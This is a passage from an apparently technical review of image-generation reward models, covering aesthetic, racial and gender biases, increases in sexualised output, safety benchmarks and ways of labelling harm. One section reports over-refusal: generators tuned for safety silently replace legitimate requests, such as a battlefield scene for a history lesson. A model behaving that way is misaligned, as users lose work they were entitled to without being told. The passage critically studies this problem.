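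Generators showed a similar pattern. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux Dev that its developers tuned with HPS v2.1 and CLIP. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, the image it made from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than the image it made from the original caption. DanceFlux drew happy faces well but often failed to draw angry, fearful or sad ones.

Tuning doesn't always have this effect. The developers of the image generator Flux Krea tuned it to their own taste instead of to average taste, and it followed prompts for unattractive images better than the other Flux models did. But it also started from a different version of Flux, so the taste it was tuned to may not explain the difference.

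Guo and colleagues next collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or film grain. For each one, they generated a clean picture of the same subject. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average, even when the prompt specified the effect.

The comparison with paintings is weaker evidence. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would put them tenth out of 12 on a leaderboard of image generators. But the paintings and the leaderboard images had different prompts, so their scores are not really comparable.

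Guo and colleagues accept that blur may be a technical fault, but they argue that sadness, darkness and unrealism are legitimate artistic choices. They also accept that a generator may default to conventional pictures that please most people, provided it follows a user who explicitly asks for something else. Google's Nano Banana followed such requests much better than the other generators they tested, so a generator can make both conventional pictures and deliberately ugly ones.

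### The taste behind the aesthetic predictor

LAION's aesthetic predictor also gives higher scores to conventional images, though it was not trained on pairwise choices. Taylor and colleagues used it to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, and these included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Nothing from the department of African, ancient American and Oceanian art reached even 6.

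Part of this gap comes from comparing pictures with photographs of objects. Of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts, only one reached 6.5. Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art, which allows a fairer comparison of styles. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted city streets, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

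Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor measures photorealism more than beauty. This fits the low scores for abstract art, but not the high scores for woodblock prints. It also doesn't fit the high scores for Impressionist paintings, which scored about as well as Realist ones. The predictor may instead give higher scores to recognisable scenes of places and people.

Its training data help explain this. About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography competition. Most of the rest were AI-generated images rated by volunteers, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of those ratings. Christoph Schuhmann, who created the predictor, decided how to combine the data largely by his own taste.

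Photographs entered in competitions with themes such as fear also tended to get lower scores, so a model trained on those scores could learn to mark down frightening images in general. The photographs that divided voters most were often unconventional, but the predictor learned only from average ratings, which don't show such disagreement.

A predictor that gives conventional scenes high scores doesn't always do the same for attractive faces. In the test with edited faces, the predictor's strongest correlation was with blond hair, at 0.37, and "Attractive" was not in its top five. Taylor and colleagues found that images with captions mentioning women were more likely to pass the 6.5 threshold, but a caption doesn't show how attractive anyone looked.

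They recommend replacing general beauty scores with scores for specific qualities, such as photorealism. A developer could then favour photorealism without treating every other style as worse.

### A bias or a preference?

Preference data can correctly record a taste for attractive faces. A Pick-a-Pic user who picks an image with a beautiful face has answered the app's question honestly, and a score that ignored this taste would predict users' choices less accurately. On this view, the taste needs no more correction than a liking for golden light.

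This is a good defence of participants who ranked faces by aesthetic preference, but not of those who ranked them by quality. An attractive face doesn't make a photograph sharper or more realistic, so if looks influenced the quality rankings, those participants were answering a different question. The same mistake occurs when a liking for attractive faces counts as evidence of a better generator on a leaderboard or in a reward model's score.

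The case for calling the preference for attractive faces a bias is strongest when it conflicts with the prompt. Someone who asks for an unattractive face has stated a preference, but HPS v2.1 gives higher scores to images that don't follow it, which puts the taste of past raters ahead of the user's request.

The generated faces that users prefer may harm other people, which someone choosing between two pictures of a face has no reason to consider. Alvero and colleagues ran a hiring experiment with 570 American adults. Participants who saw highly attractive generated faces then rated candidates with ordinary photographs as less trustworthy and less suitable for the job, and selected fewer of them for interviews. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

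The two answers lead to different decisions about even a plain prompt like "a photo of a face". If most users want an attractive face even when they don't say so, the correction that Mannering and colleagues propose will make the score worse at predicting which images users choose. Testing the corrected scores on users' actual choices would show how much accuracy they lose, but developers would still have to decide whether a more ordinary range of faces justifies the loss.

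## Do the scores treat people differently by race and gender?

A score that rises with a pretty face might also rise with lighter skin or, for women, with less clothing. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested this by altering images to raise their scores and recording how the people in them changed. They also scored sets of closely matched images of different people. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced the effects of raters' choices through reward models to the video generators tuned with those models.

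Terms such as "White" and "female" here describe how a person in an image appears, usually according to an automated classifier, because generated people have no race or gender of their own.

### Less clothing, mostly on women

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to adjust the starting noise in three one-step generators, with one scorer at a time. Their prompts, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", combined two genders, six ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations, such as eating a pizza or standing next to a fire hydrant. Shorter versions that left out the ethnicity, the situation or both brought the total to 504 prompts. None of them asks for nudity.

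A classifier graded each image as neutral, low, medium or high for NSFW content, before and after 100 optimisation steps. The researchers counted everything above neutral as NSFW, so a mildly suggestive image counted as much as an explicit one. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of NSFW images by 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men.

The NSFW classifier may flag women more readily than men for the same amount of bare skin. The researchers also measured the fraction of the visible person that was bare skin, excluding the face. Optimising for PickScore increased this fraction 2.3 times as much for women as for men, close to the ratio of 2.7 for the NSFW rate. Classifier bias is therefore unlikely to fully explain the gap between women and men.

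Any change to the noise might have some effect of this kind, so the researchers included a baseline called Incompression, which has no training data. It divides an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, separates each block into coarse and fine patterns as JPEG compression does, and measures the share of fine patterns that are strong enough to matter. PickScore increased both NSFW content and bare skin more than any other reward tested.

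But the paper contradicts itself about what the baseline rewards. According to the main text, it rewards fine detail, but the formula in the appendix, $r = 1-S$, rewards smooth images. Skin is smoother than most clothing, so a reward for smoothness might encourage nudity. A reward for detail might discourage it, which would make PickScore look worse by comparison. The baseline may therefore not be neutral about clothing, even though it has not learned prejudice from anyone. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that it may have unintended biases.

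Like PickScore, ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor raised the NSFW rate more for women than for men with the generator SD-Turbo. This is surprising for ImageReward, because its annotators were told to rank pornographic images lower.

### When a neutral prompt produces a White doctor

The next experiment tested whether raising a score changes a person's apparent race when the prompt doesn't mention it. Abdel Magid and colleagues needed images of people from different groups to start with, but image generators rarely produce such variety from a prompt like "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They therefore searched for starting noise that would produce each group:

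1. They used the generator FLUX.1-dev to make three reference images for each of 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, with all three stated in the prompt.
2. They adjusted random noise until the one-step generator's image resembled the references according to CLIP. The prompt named the person's gender for the first 200 steps and left it out for the next 200.
3. They ran ReNO from this noise with the neutral prompt, and compared the person's apparent race before and after.

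They classified generated images by race and gender using portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had self-reported both. They averaged CLIP's image vectors for the portraits in each of eight groups, such as Latino women, and assigned each generated image to the group whose average was most similar to the image's own vector.

| Scorer | Non-White images classified as White after optimisation |
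|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP without preference training | 36.2% |

Images that started out White overwhelmingly stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the images classified as female into ones classified as male, and CLIP turned more than 26%.

The artificial starting noise could explain some of this. Noise that produces a Black doctor from a neutral prompt may be unusual, and almost any change to it might return the generator to its default. But when the researchers adjusted the noise to *lower* the score, non-White people mostly stayed non-White. With HPS v2 and ImageReward, more people who were not Black came to be classified as Black. If the generator were only returning to its default, people should have become White whether the score was raised or lowered, so the scores probably caused much of the change.

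The classifier is another weakness. It relies on studio portraits, which look very different from an image of a firefighter standing in front of a truck, so some labels are probably wrong. Both the classifier and HPS v2 are based on CLIP, so raising an image's HPS v2 score might also change the image in ways that cause the classifier to mislabel it. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ImageReward is based on BLIP and had a similar effect. The researchers considered classifying skin tone instead, but lighting affected the results too much. Having people label a sample of the images would show how often the classifier is wrong.

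The comparison with CLIP is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO's default weights, which were 5.0 for HPS v2, 1.0 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP. The scorers use different scales, so these weights don't show which scorer affected the noise most, but nothing ensured that the effects were equal. If CLIP had a weaker effect, its images would have changed less in every respect, including race. The difference between 36.2% and 89.2% may therefore overstate how much preference training added.

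These experiments changed only the starting noise. Tuning a generator's weights on the same scores could have a stronger or weaker effect.

### Scoring matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored unmodified images from three datasets. Each dataset contains matched images that differ mainly in the person's race or gender. CausalFace contains faces, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS also show people at work or in other settings. The prompts included "A photo of a/an {occupation}" and "A photo of a {value} person", where the value was a word such as "honest" or "poor".

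For each scorer, dataset and prompt, they fitted the regression

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender}) + \epsilon$$

after putting the scores on a common scale. Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ measure how much the score changes with race and gender, and $\beta_3$ allows the gender gap to differ between races.

On average across the scorers, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation. The scorers tended to give men higher scores for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and women higher scores for jobs that mostly women do. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, probably because a uniform or workplace gives the scorer other evidence of the person's job.

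This is roughly what we would expect from CLIP even without preference training. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and its ideal score is, up to a constant,

$$s(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x\mid y)$ is the probability that image $y$ has caption $x$. For an image of a woman $y_f$ and an image of a man $y_m$, the difference is

$$s(x,y_f)-s(x,y_m) = \log\frac{p(x\mid y_f)}{p(x\mid y_m)}$$

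If web images of women are nine times as likely as those of men to have the caption "a nurse", an ideally trained CLIP model would score an image of a woman $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ higher for that caption than an image of a man. The real CLIP only approximates this ideal, but it can learn such a stereotype even if no rater compares two images of nurses.

Employment statistics don't fully explain the pattern. Men also scored higher for many jobs that women mostly do, but women did not score higher for jobs that men mostly do.

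To compare races, the researchers ranked the matched images by score. With both HPS v2 and ImageReward, images of White people ranked highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt used a negative word such as "dishonest". The researchers suggest this could explain why raising these scores turned people White.

But the same ranking would appear if the images of White people were better made. The matched images can also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair or background.

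VQAScore, which measures prompt fidelity, gives clearer evidence of a racial stereotype. It ranked images of White people above images of Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. The images were the same for both sets of prompts, so a difference in image quality can't explain the reversal.

### Men and women in the preference data

Cai and colleagues looked for imbalances in the choices themselves. They searched HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic for images of people doing any of 42 activities, such as baking, fishing or sweeping. Three vision-language models identified each person's apparent gender and ethnicity. This left 28,783 records from HPD v2 and 14,958 from Pick-a-Pic.

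When one image in a pair showed a man and the other a woman, HPD v2 raters more often chose the man for 18 of the 26 activities with enough pairs. Pick-a-Pic raters more often chose the woman for 11 of 18.

Neither result is strong. If each activity were equally likely to favor men or women, men would win at least 18 of 26 about 4% of the time, and women would win at least 11 of 18 about 24% of the time. Counting activities also gives an activity with a handful of pairs the same weight as one with thousands.

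Even a reliable difference would not show that raters preferred men. HPD v2 contains images from generators of very unequal quality. Suppose a strong generator draws a man 70% of the time, a weak one does so 40% of the time, and raters choose the strong generator's image in 80% of pairs without caring about gender. Among pairs with one man and one woman, the man then wins

$$\frac{0.7\times0.6\times0.8 + 0.3\times0.4\times0.2}{0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.4} = \frac{0.36}{0.54} \approx 67\%$$

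of the time. Prompts could have a similar effect. A rater who chooses a man for "a king on his throne" may just be choosing the image that matches the prompt.

The ethnicity figures are even harder to interpret because they don't measure how often raters chose White people when they could have chosen someone else. Cai and colleagues report a "strong preference" for White people, who make up 43.34% of the distribution in HPD v2 and 40.08% in Pick-a-Pic. If 43% of the images available to HPD v2's raters showed White people, choosing at random would produce about the same figure. If 60% did, the raters would have chosen White people less often than chance.

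### Comparing reward models with untuned CLIP

Cai and colleagues also tested the reward models on images they had generated with FLUX. They made 100 images for each prompt, varying the person's gender, ethnicity and activity. For 97 of the 100 images checked, at least two of three human annotators agreed that the image showed the intended attributes.

To measure gender bias, they scored images of men and women with a prompt such as "An East Asian person is baking", followed by a description of the setting. They divided the scores by their standard deviation and subtracted the women's average from the men's. For ethnicity, they used prompts that mentioned only "a person", then converted the average scores of seven ethnic groups into shares with a softmax. If the averages were equal, each group's share would be 14.3%.

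| Scorer | Men's average score minus women's | Share for White people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without preference training | −0.07 | 16.1% |
| HPS v2 | 0.60 | 10.1% |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 12.4% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 15.0% |

HPS v2 strongly favoured men. If the scores are roughly normal, a random image of a man would outscore a random image of a woman about two times in three. The other three scorers slightly favoured women, but neither PickScore nor HPS v2.1 differed from CLIP by more than chance could explain. PickScore's preference also varied by race, favouring women in images of Latino people and men in images of Indian people.

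All three reward models started from CLIP, which was nearly neutral, so HPS v2's preference for men must have come from its additional training. The difference between HPS v2 and HPS v2.1 also suggests that the training data matter, but the data for HPS v2.1 are not public.

The results for ethnicity contradict Cai and colleagues' conclusion that reward models amplify a preference for White people in the datasets. All three models gave White people a smaller share than CLIP did, though PickScore's decrease was not statistically significant.

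These results also differ from those of Abdel Magid and colleagues, who found that HPS v2 ranked White people highest. Cai and colleagues used scenes of people doing things, while much of Abdel Magid and colleagues' test used faces and prompts about character or occupation. The two teams also used images from different generators and may not have used the same release of HPS v2. A scorer may favour White people in portraits but not in scenes of activities such as fishing. Running both teams' scorers on both sets of images would help explain the difference.

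### Tuning video generators

Developers also use image reward models to tune video generators, by scoring individual frames. Cai and colleagues tuned one video generator separately with three reward models, then made ten videos for each prompt and classified the people in them. They measured gender bias as

$$\text{PBS}_G = \frac{N_{\text{man}}-N_{\text{woman}}}{N_{\text{man}}+N_{\text{woman}}}$$

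so the share of men is $(1+\text{PBS}_G)/2$. The table gives this share for prompts that named an ethnicity but not a gender. The share of White people comes from prompts that mentioned only "a person".

| Reward model used for tuning | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89% |
| HPS v2 | 96% | 87% |
| HPS v2.1 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | 69% | 88% |

The changes in gender mostly match the reward models' own biases. HPS v2 favoured men, and tuning with it made the videos even more male. HPS v2.1 and PickScore favoured women only very slightly, but tuning with them lowered the share of men by 29 and 21 percentage points, respectively, making the videos much more balanced. This is consistent with tuning amplifying a weak bias into an obvious one, and it matches the shift towards female faces that Mannering and colleagues saw in tuned image generators.

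The White shares here are recalculated from Cai and colleagues' scores. They define each ethnicity's score as its share minus one-seventh, since there are seven groups, but they seem to have subtracted one divided by the number of groups that appeared in the videos. The scores add up to zero across only those groups, and under the stated definition, the score of −0.238 for Black people before tuning would imply a negative share. Four groups appeared before tuning and only two after tuning with HPS v2, so the reported score for White people fell from 0.64 to 0.37 although their share hardly changed.

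Tuning also made people's apparent gender more consistent within each video. With HPS v2, the share of videos in which apparent gender stayed the same in all 16 sampled frames rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. Cai and colleagues worry that smoother videos make stereotypes look more natural.

A reward model's bias doesn't always determine the bias of a generator tuned with it. Another video generator, T2V-Turbo-V1, was tuned with HPS v2.1 and two other scoring models. Its share of men was 92%, compared with 88% for the generator it was built from, even though HPS v2.1 lowered that share when used alone.

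### Where the bias comes from

These biases could come from the raters' choices, the images they saw, the prompts, or the CLIP or BLIP model the scorer started from. To isolate the effect of the raters' choices, researchers need to change those choices while keeping everything else the same.

Cai and colleagues made 2.94 million pairs of FLUX images, each with one image of a man and one of a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. They then trained two CLIP-based reward models on artificial choices between the images, which always favored the man for the first model and the woman for the second. The first model scored men 1.53 standard deviations higher than women, and the second scored women 0.74 standard deviations higher than men. When they tuned the video generator with these models, the share of men in its output was 98% with the first and 65% with the second.

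This shows that choices alone can create a gender bias and pass it on to a generator. It doesn't show how much of the bias in real reward models comes from raters, because no real group of raters always chooses men. Men remained the majority even with the model trained to prefer women, so the original generator's bias also matters.

The comparison with CLIP rules out the starting model as the main source of HPS v2's preference for men, but it can't show whether the preference comes from the raters' choices or from the images and prompts in HPD v2. A better test would use only pairs with a neutral prompt and two images from the same generator, one of a man and one of a woman. If raters still chose the image of the man more often, their preferences would be a much more likely explanation.

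As Mannering and colleagues added lipstick to images of faces, CLIP's scores fell (a correlation of −0.31), while PickScore's rose (0.51). Preference training seems to have reversed CLIP's response to a feature associated with women. Pick-a-Pic users may have liked faces with makeup, or the better images in their pairs may have contained more such faces.

Racial bias is harder to trace. CLIP turned 36.2% of non-White people White without any preference training, so some of the tendency probably existed before that training. HPS v2 had a much larger effect, but the unequal optimisation makes it hard to tell how much its training added. ImageReward's effect could come from BLIP or from its annotators, and Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test BLIP on its own.

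The images available to raters were also unbalanced. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 mostly generated White people for most of the occupations tested. If both images show a White doctor, race cannot influence the choice, so this imbalance doesn't directly train a reward model to prefer White people. But a generator trained on more White faces may draw them better. Raters who chose the better-drawn face would then train the reward model to favour White people, even if they had no racial preference.

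Sexualised images of women could come from several of these sources. In an earlier audit of Pick-a-Pic, Abdel Magid and colleagues found sexualised images with prompts as plain as "An asian woman" and "Japanese redhead woman". PickScore was trained on such choices, which is consistent with its large effect on the NSFW rate. But the audit left out the rejected images. If those were just as sexualised, the choices would not have taught PickScore to prefer nudity.

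The problem also existed in web data before anyone collected these preferences. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) found that searches of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images and captions, returned pornography even for terms weakly associated with women. A model trained on such data could learn to associate women with nudity. That could help explain why the aesthetic predictor, which is built on CLIP and did not learn from pairwise choices, also raised the NSFW rate more for women.

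Comparing the chosen and rejected images in Pick-a-Pic would help show whether its users contributed to the problem. If the chosen images of women were sexualised more often than the rejected images for the same prompts, PickScore could have learned the preference from users. If there were no difference, CLIP would be a more likely source.

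## Can ethical judgement be added to the data or the score?

Before adding ethical judgement, developers need to know whether existing scorers already give harmful images lower scores. They can't tell from accuracy on ordinary preference data, because harm probably decides few of the pairs. For *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) therefore built pairs in which one image is clearly more harmful than the other.

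### Do the scorers notice harm?

MJ-Bench tests scorers on prompt fidelity, image quality, safety and bias. The safety part has 574 pairs of images, and the scorer should give the tamer image in each pair the higher score. About a hundred pairs concern crime, shock or disgust. To make these, Chen and colleagues took prompts that tend to produce disturbing images, had a language model delete the one or two most harmful words, and generated one image from the original prompt and one from the edited prompt. The other 472 pairs concern nudity. For these, they collected explicit images and used an inpainting model, which redraws part of a picture, to cover the exposed areas with clothing.

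They also tested general vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged the images by written criteria. The table gives the percentage of pairs each scorer judged correctly. The last column shows the bias test, where a correct scorer rates both people about equally.

| Scorer | Image quality, ties left out | Safety, ties left out | Safety, ties counted as errors | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
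| CLIP | 68.4 | 33.3 | 12.7 | 57.4 |
| PickScore | 89.6 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 |
| HPS v2.1 | 93.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 | 55.0 |
| ImageReward | 81.8 | 38.7 | 24.9 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 100.0 | 35.3 | 65.8 |
| Gemini Ultra | 96.7 | 95.1 | 13.1 | 55.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.4 | 78.9 | 13.4 | 57.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 51.6 | 50.2 | 24.8 | 83.7 |

Excluding ties, all three preference scorers gave the higher score to the unsafe image more often than to the safe one. CLIP did so even more often, so preference training probably didn't create the problem and may have reduced it slightly.

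For 177 of the nudity pairs, a language model wrote a prompt designed to steer the scorer towards the explicit image, such as a request for a Renaissance painting of a woman in a "revealing stance". A scorer that measures how well an image fits its prompt should get many of these pairs wrong. Inpainting can also leave visible flaws, which would lower the safe image's score for quality. The results therefore don't show that nudity itself raises the scores. But if the scorers learned to penalise harmful images, the penalty was too small to outweigh these other effects.

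GPT-4o's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It never preferred the unsafe image, but if both safety columns cover the same pairs, it must have rated about 65% of them as ties, despite instructions that discouraged ties. PickScore tied on only about 12% and chose the unsafe image in roughly half of all pairs.

For the bias test, Chen and colleagues edited pictures of people to vary their age, race, gender, nationality or religion, and had each scorer rate how likely the person was to have a given job or degree. A scorer passed if its scores for two versions differed by less than a set threshold. PickScore did much worse than CLIP, but a scorer that gave every image the same score would get 100%. The small vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7b scored highest on this test but was barely better than guessing on safety and quality, so it may have done well only because it is insensitive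 to differences between images.

Chen and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the choices of each of six judges and asked people to rank the resulting generators. On safety, the generator tuned with Gemini Ultra had the best average rank, 1.64, and the one tuned with HPS v2.1 had the worst, 2.39. Without ties, the six ranks would average 3.5, so people must have declared many ties, and the differences were probably modest. The generator tuned with HPS v2.1 ranked first on prompt fidelity. All the vision-language models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well be better at detecting harm.

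### Having a model rate harmlessness

Developers can use this ability by having a vision-language model label the training data. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024) used GPT-4 Vision, a predecessor of GPT-4o, to create VisionPrefer, a dataset of 1.2 million pairwise choices, none of which came from a human rater. This is a different team from the one that built HPS.

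The reward model VP-Score, which uses ImageReward's design, was trained on image pairs ranked by GPT-4 Vision. The researchers took prompts from DiffusionDB, removed those that a detector rated as NSFW, and generated four images for each remaining prompt. GPT-4 Vision rated every image from 1 to 5 for prompt fidelity, aesthetic appeal, image quality and harmlessness, and gave a reason for each rating. In each pair, the image with the higher average across the four ratings won.

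The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several reward models and generated a thousand images from unsafe prompts. An NSFW detector flagged 22.3% of the images after tuning with PickScore, 21.1% with HPS v2 and 4.4% with VP-Score. When they retrained VP-Score without the harmlessness ratings, the rate rose to 20.2%. Those ratings must therefore account for nearly all of VP-Score's advantage.

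This effect is surprisingly large, given that VisionPrefer compares images made from the same prompt, so any harm in the subject itself cancels out. The researchers had also filtered the prompts, and GPT-4 Vision gave most images the top rating for harmlessness. The remaining differences between images were evidently enough for the reward model to learn something about harm once the labels included harmlessness.

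The gain in safety didn't make the images noticeably less popular. On prompts from DiffusionDB, people preferred images from the generator tuned with VP-Score to the original generator's 58.0% of the time, compared with 58.2% when it was tuned with HPS v2 and 57.9% with PickScore.

It is less clear how well GPT-4 Vision judges harm. Wu, Huang and Wei compared its choices with people's overall choices in two existing datasets and found about 70% agreement. But a model could often agree with those choices and still be bad at recognising what demeans people.

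The researchers' standards also affect the ratings. Their instructions reserve a 5 for images suitable for everyone. They assign a 4 to "mild satire" and a 3 to "political and social commentary", along with implied nudity and moderate violence. Tuning on these ratings could make political cartoons blander, and counting NSFW images would not reveal this change.

### Making a safe version of each image

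Instead of looking for differences in harm between existing images, researchers can create them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, a method first released as SafetyDPO, do this in four steps:

1. A language model writes a prompt about an unsafe concept, such as homicide. There are 723 concepts in seven categories, including hate, violence and sexual content.
2. A language model removes the unsafe concept from the prompt and changes as little else as possible.
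3. The generator that they want to tune makes an image from each prompt.
4. The generator trains on the pair with the Diffusion-DPO loss, with the safe image as the winner. It does this once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe one.

Because the two images come from different prompts, the preference between them can now reflect harm in the subject, which images from a single prompt would share. If the unsafe prompt asks for a murder, the winning image is a similar scene without one, so the generator learns to leave the murder out. Training on the safe prompt as well helps it keep following harmless requests.

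Liu and colleagues trained a separate set of LoRA weights for each category, then merged them. They used two automatic classifiers to measure how often unsafe prompts led to inappropriate images. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rate fell from 51% to 7% on the researchers' own test prompts, and from 36% to 11% and 52% to 16% on two collections of prompts that people had written. The same classifiers flagged 6% of the images that the untuned model generated from everyday captions in COCO, so 7% is close to the rate for ordinary requests.

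The effect on other images seems small. CLIP's measure of prompt fidelity on COCO captions fell from 33.5 to 32.3. FID, where lower is better, rose from 69.8 to 71.0. It rose more for SDXL, from 68.9 to 75.2, but FID predicts people's preferences poorly, so a comparison by human judges would be more informative.

The researchers also tried to teach the generator to refuse. When the winning image was plain black, the classifiers still flagged 21% of outputs, and FID rose to 85.4. When it was the unsafe image overlaid with a warning sign, they flagged 16%. Substituting a safe scene worked much better, but users may not realise that the generator has changed their request. Someone who asks for a battlefield covered with corpses for a history lesson might get an empty field.

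This is the image generator's version of over-refusal, where a safety measure blocks legitimate requests. Tests on COCO captions can't detect much of it, because few captions come close to what the safety measure is meant to block. The separate LoRA weights give some reason for concern. The set trained on sexual content also reduced the rate of flagged images for violent prompts from 54% to 25%. The set trained on hate had a lower rate for sexual prompts (11%) than the set trained on sexual content (16%).

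Liu and colleagues suggest that different categories share visual features, such as blood. But a generator tuned on any one set may also have learned to avoid disturbing content in general. Researchers could check this by giving it legitimate prompts close to the boundary, such as requests for a breastfeeding guide, an anatomy lesson or a war memorial, and counting how often it leaves out what the user asked for.

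Even a low error rate can matter, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the tuned generator alters 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it would alter 90 harmful ones and 495 harmless ones.

### Starting from written judgements

In VisionPrefer and AlignGuard, a language model or vision-language model makes most of the decisions about harm. Some earlier work started from people's moral judgements of sentences rather than images. *Localization and Manipulation of Immoral Visual Cues for Safe Text to Image* (2024) explains that no large dataset of immoral images was available and that building a reliable one would be difficult. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on descriptions of actions that people should or shouldn't take, such as "I punched my friend", and used CLIP to apply it to pictures.

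*Ensuring Visual Commonsense Morality for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) uses the same approach to find the part of an image that makes it immoral and paint over it. One of its examples is an image generated from the prompt "A baby holding a sword".

These classifiers learn directly from judgements of right and wrong, but they classify the action shown in a picture rather than the picture itself. Punching a friend is wrong, but a picture of it could be a film still or part of an anti-bullying campaign. A classifier trained on a sentence describing the punch has no basis for distinguishing these pictures from one that celebrates the violence.

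Developers can also state the principles they want a generator to follow. *Embedding an Ethical Mind* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2024) does this with LiVO, a method that aims to reduce social bias and offensive content. LiVO trains only a "value encoder" that can be added to an existing generator.

People can read written principles and object to them, which is hard to do with PickScore's weights. But a principle such as "do not demean people" doesn't settle whether a particular caricature is demeaning. Someone still has to decide which images comply, and those decisions may matter more than the wording.

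The rules can vary widely, as they do for nudity. ImageReward's guidelines allow it when the prompt calls for art, and VisionPrefer's guidelines score non-sexual nudity in art 4 out of 5. MJ-Bench treats an artistic description as a possible attempt to get around the rules. Each approach can be reasonable for some purpose, but a scorer that follows one will make mistakes according to another.

### Whose judgement of harm?

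Writing better rules won't remove disagreement if people find different images harmful. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement in *Whose View of Safety?* using a dataset called DIVE. They recruited 637 raters through the research platform Prolific, in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups. The groups covered every combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities, such as Black women aged 18 to 27.

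The raters judged 1,000 generated images together with their prompts. The images covered sexual content, violence and bias, and came from a public challenge in which people tried to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. For each image, raters said on a five-point scale how harmful they found it themselves and how harmful others would find it, with the option to answer that they were unsure.

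Rastogi and colleagues give two totals, 35,164 and 31,980 responses. The smaller one averages about 50 responses per rater and about 32 per image, and it probably excludes responses from people who failed the attention checks.

Overall agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, the researchers chose images that had divided earlier raters, so agreement on a random sample of generated images would probably be higher.

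Women tended to give higher harm ratings than men, and Black raters higher ratings than White raters. A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 probability of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen man, and a randomly chosen Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen White rater. A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference between the groups. The probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when people judged how harmful others would find the image. Differences by age were tiny.

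These differences are real but modest, so a rater's group is a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular image. Much of the disagreement must be between people in the same group.

The combinations of age and ethnicity were more revealing. To measure how distinctive each group's judgements were, the researchers calculated

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

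A value above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. The value was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole, but 1.39 for those aged 18 to 27, 1.30 for those aged 28 to 43, and only 1.06 for those aged 44 and over. Grouping raters by ethnicity alone would hide this variation with age. Agreement was still limited. If the youngest group agreed with outsiders at the overall rate of 0.24, its value of 1.39 would put agreement within the group at about 0.33.

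A single harm label doesn't show how raters' judgements differ. Suppose ten people rate two images from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). Seven give the first image a 1 and three give it a 5, while eight give the second a 2 and two give it a 3. Both images average 2.2, and a majority vote would label both safe. But three raters find the first extremely harmful and the other seven find it harmless, while all ten find the second slightly harmful.

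The first image needs a closer look because the three raters might share a background that helps them recognise an insult, or they might just have stricter standards. DIVE can help distinguish these cases because it records who gave each rating and includes more than 5,000 written comments. But each image has only about one rater from each of the 30 groups, so the data can show a group's general tendencies but not its view of a particular image. The researchers also didn't balance the raters by religion, although some of the images concern it. For example, Muslim raters' views would be especially relevant to the image generated from the prompt "muslim drinking".

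### One score or several?

A developer who can measure harm still has to decide whether to include it in the preference score. A combined score might take the form

$$s = u - \lambda h$$

where $u$ is how much people like the image, $h$ is how harmful it is, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to harm. A harmful image then beats a harmless one whenever its advantage in $u$ is greater than $\lambda$ times the difference in harm.

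VP-Score's training labels average four ratings for each image, covering prompt fidelity, appeal, quality and harmlessness. An image rated 5 on the first three but 1 for harmlessness averages 4.0, while an image rated 4, 3 and 3, with a 5 for harmlessness, averages 3.75. The first image ranks higher, even though a harmlessness rating of 1 can mean explicit sexual content or real violence.

The alternative is to keep the two measures separate and set a limit on harm:

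$$\text{maximise } u \quad \text{subject to } h \le c$$

Here $c$ is the most harm the developer will accept, and no amount of beauty can make up for exceeding it.

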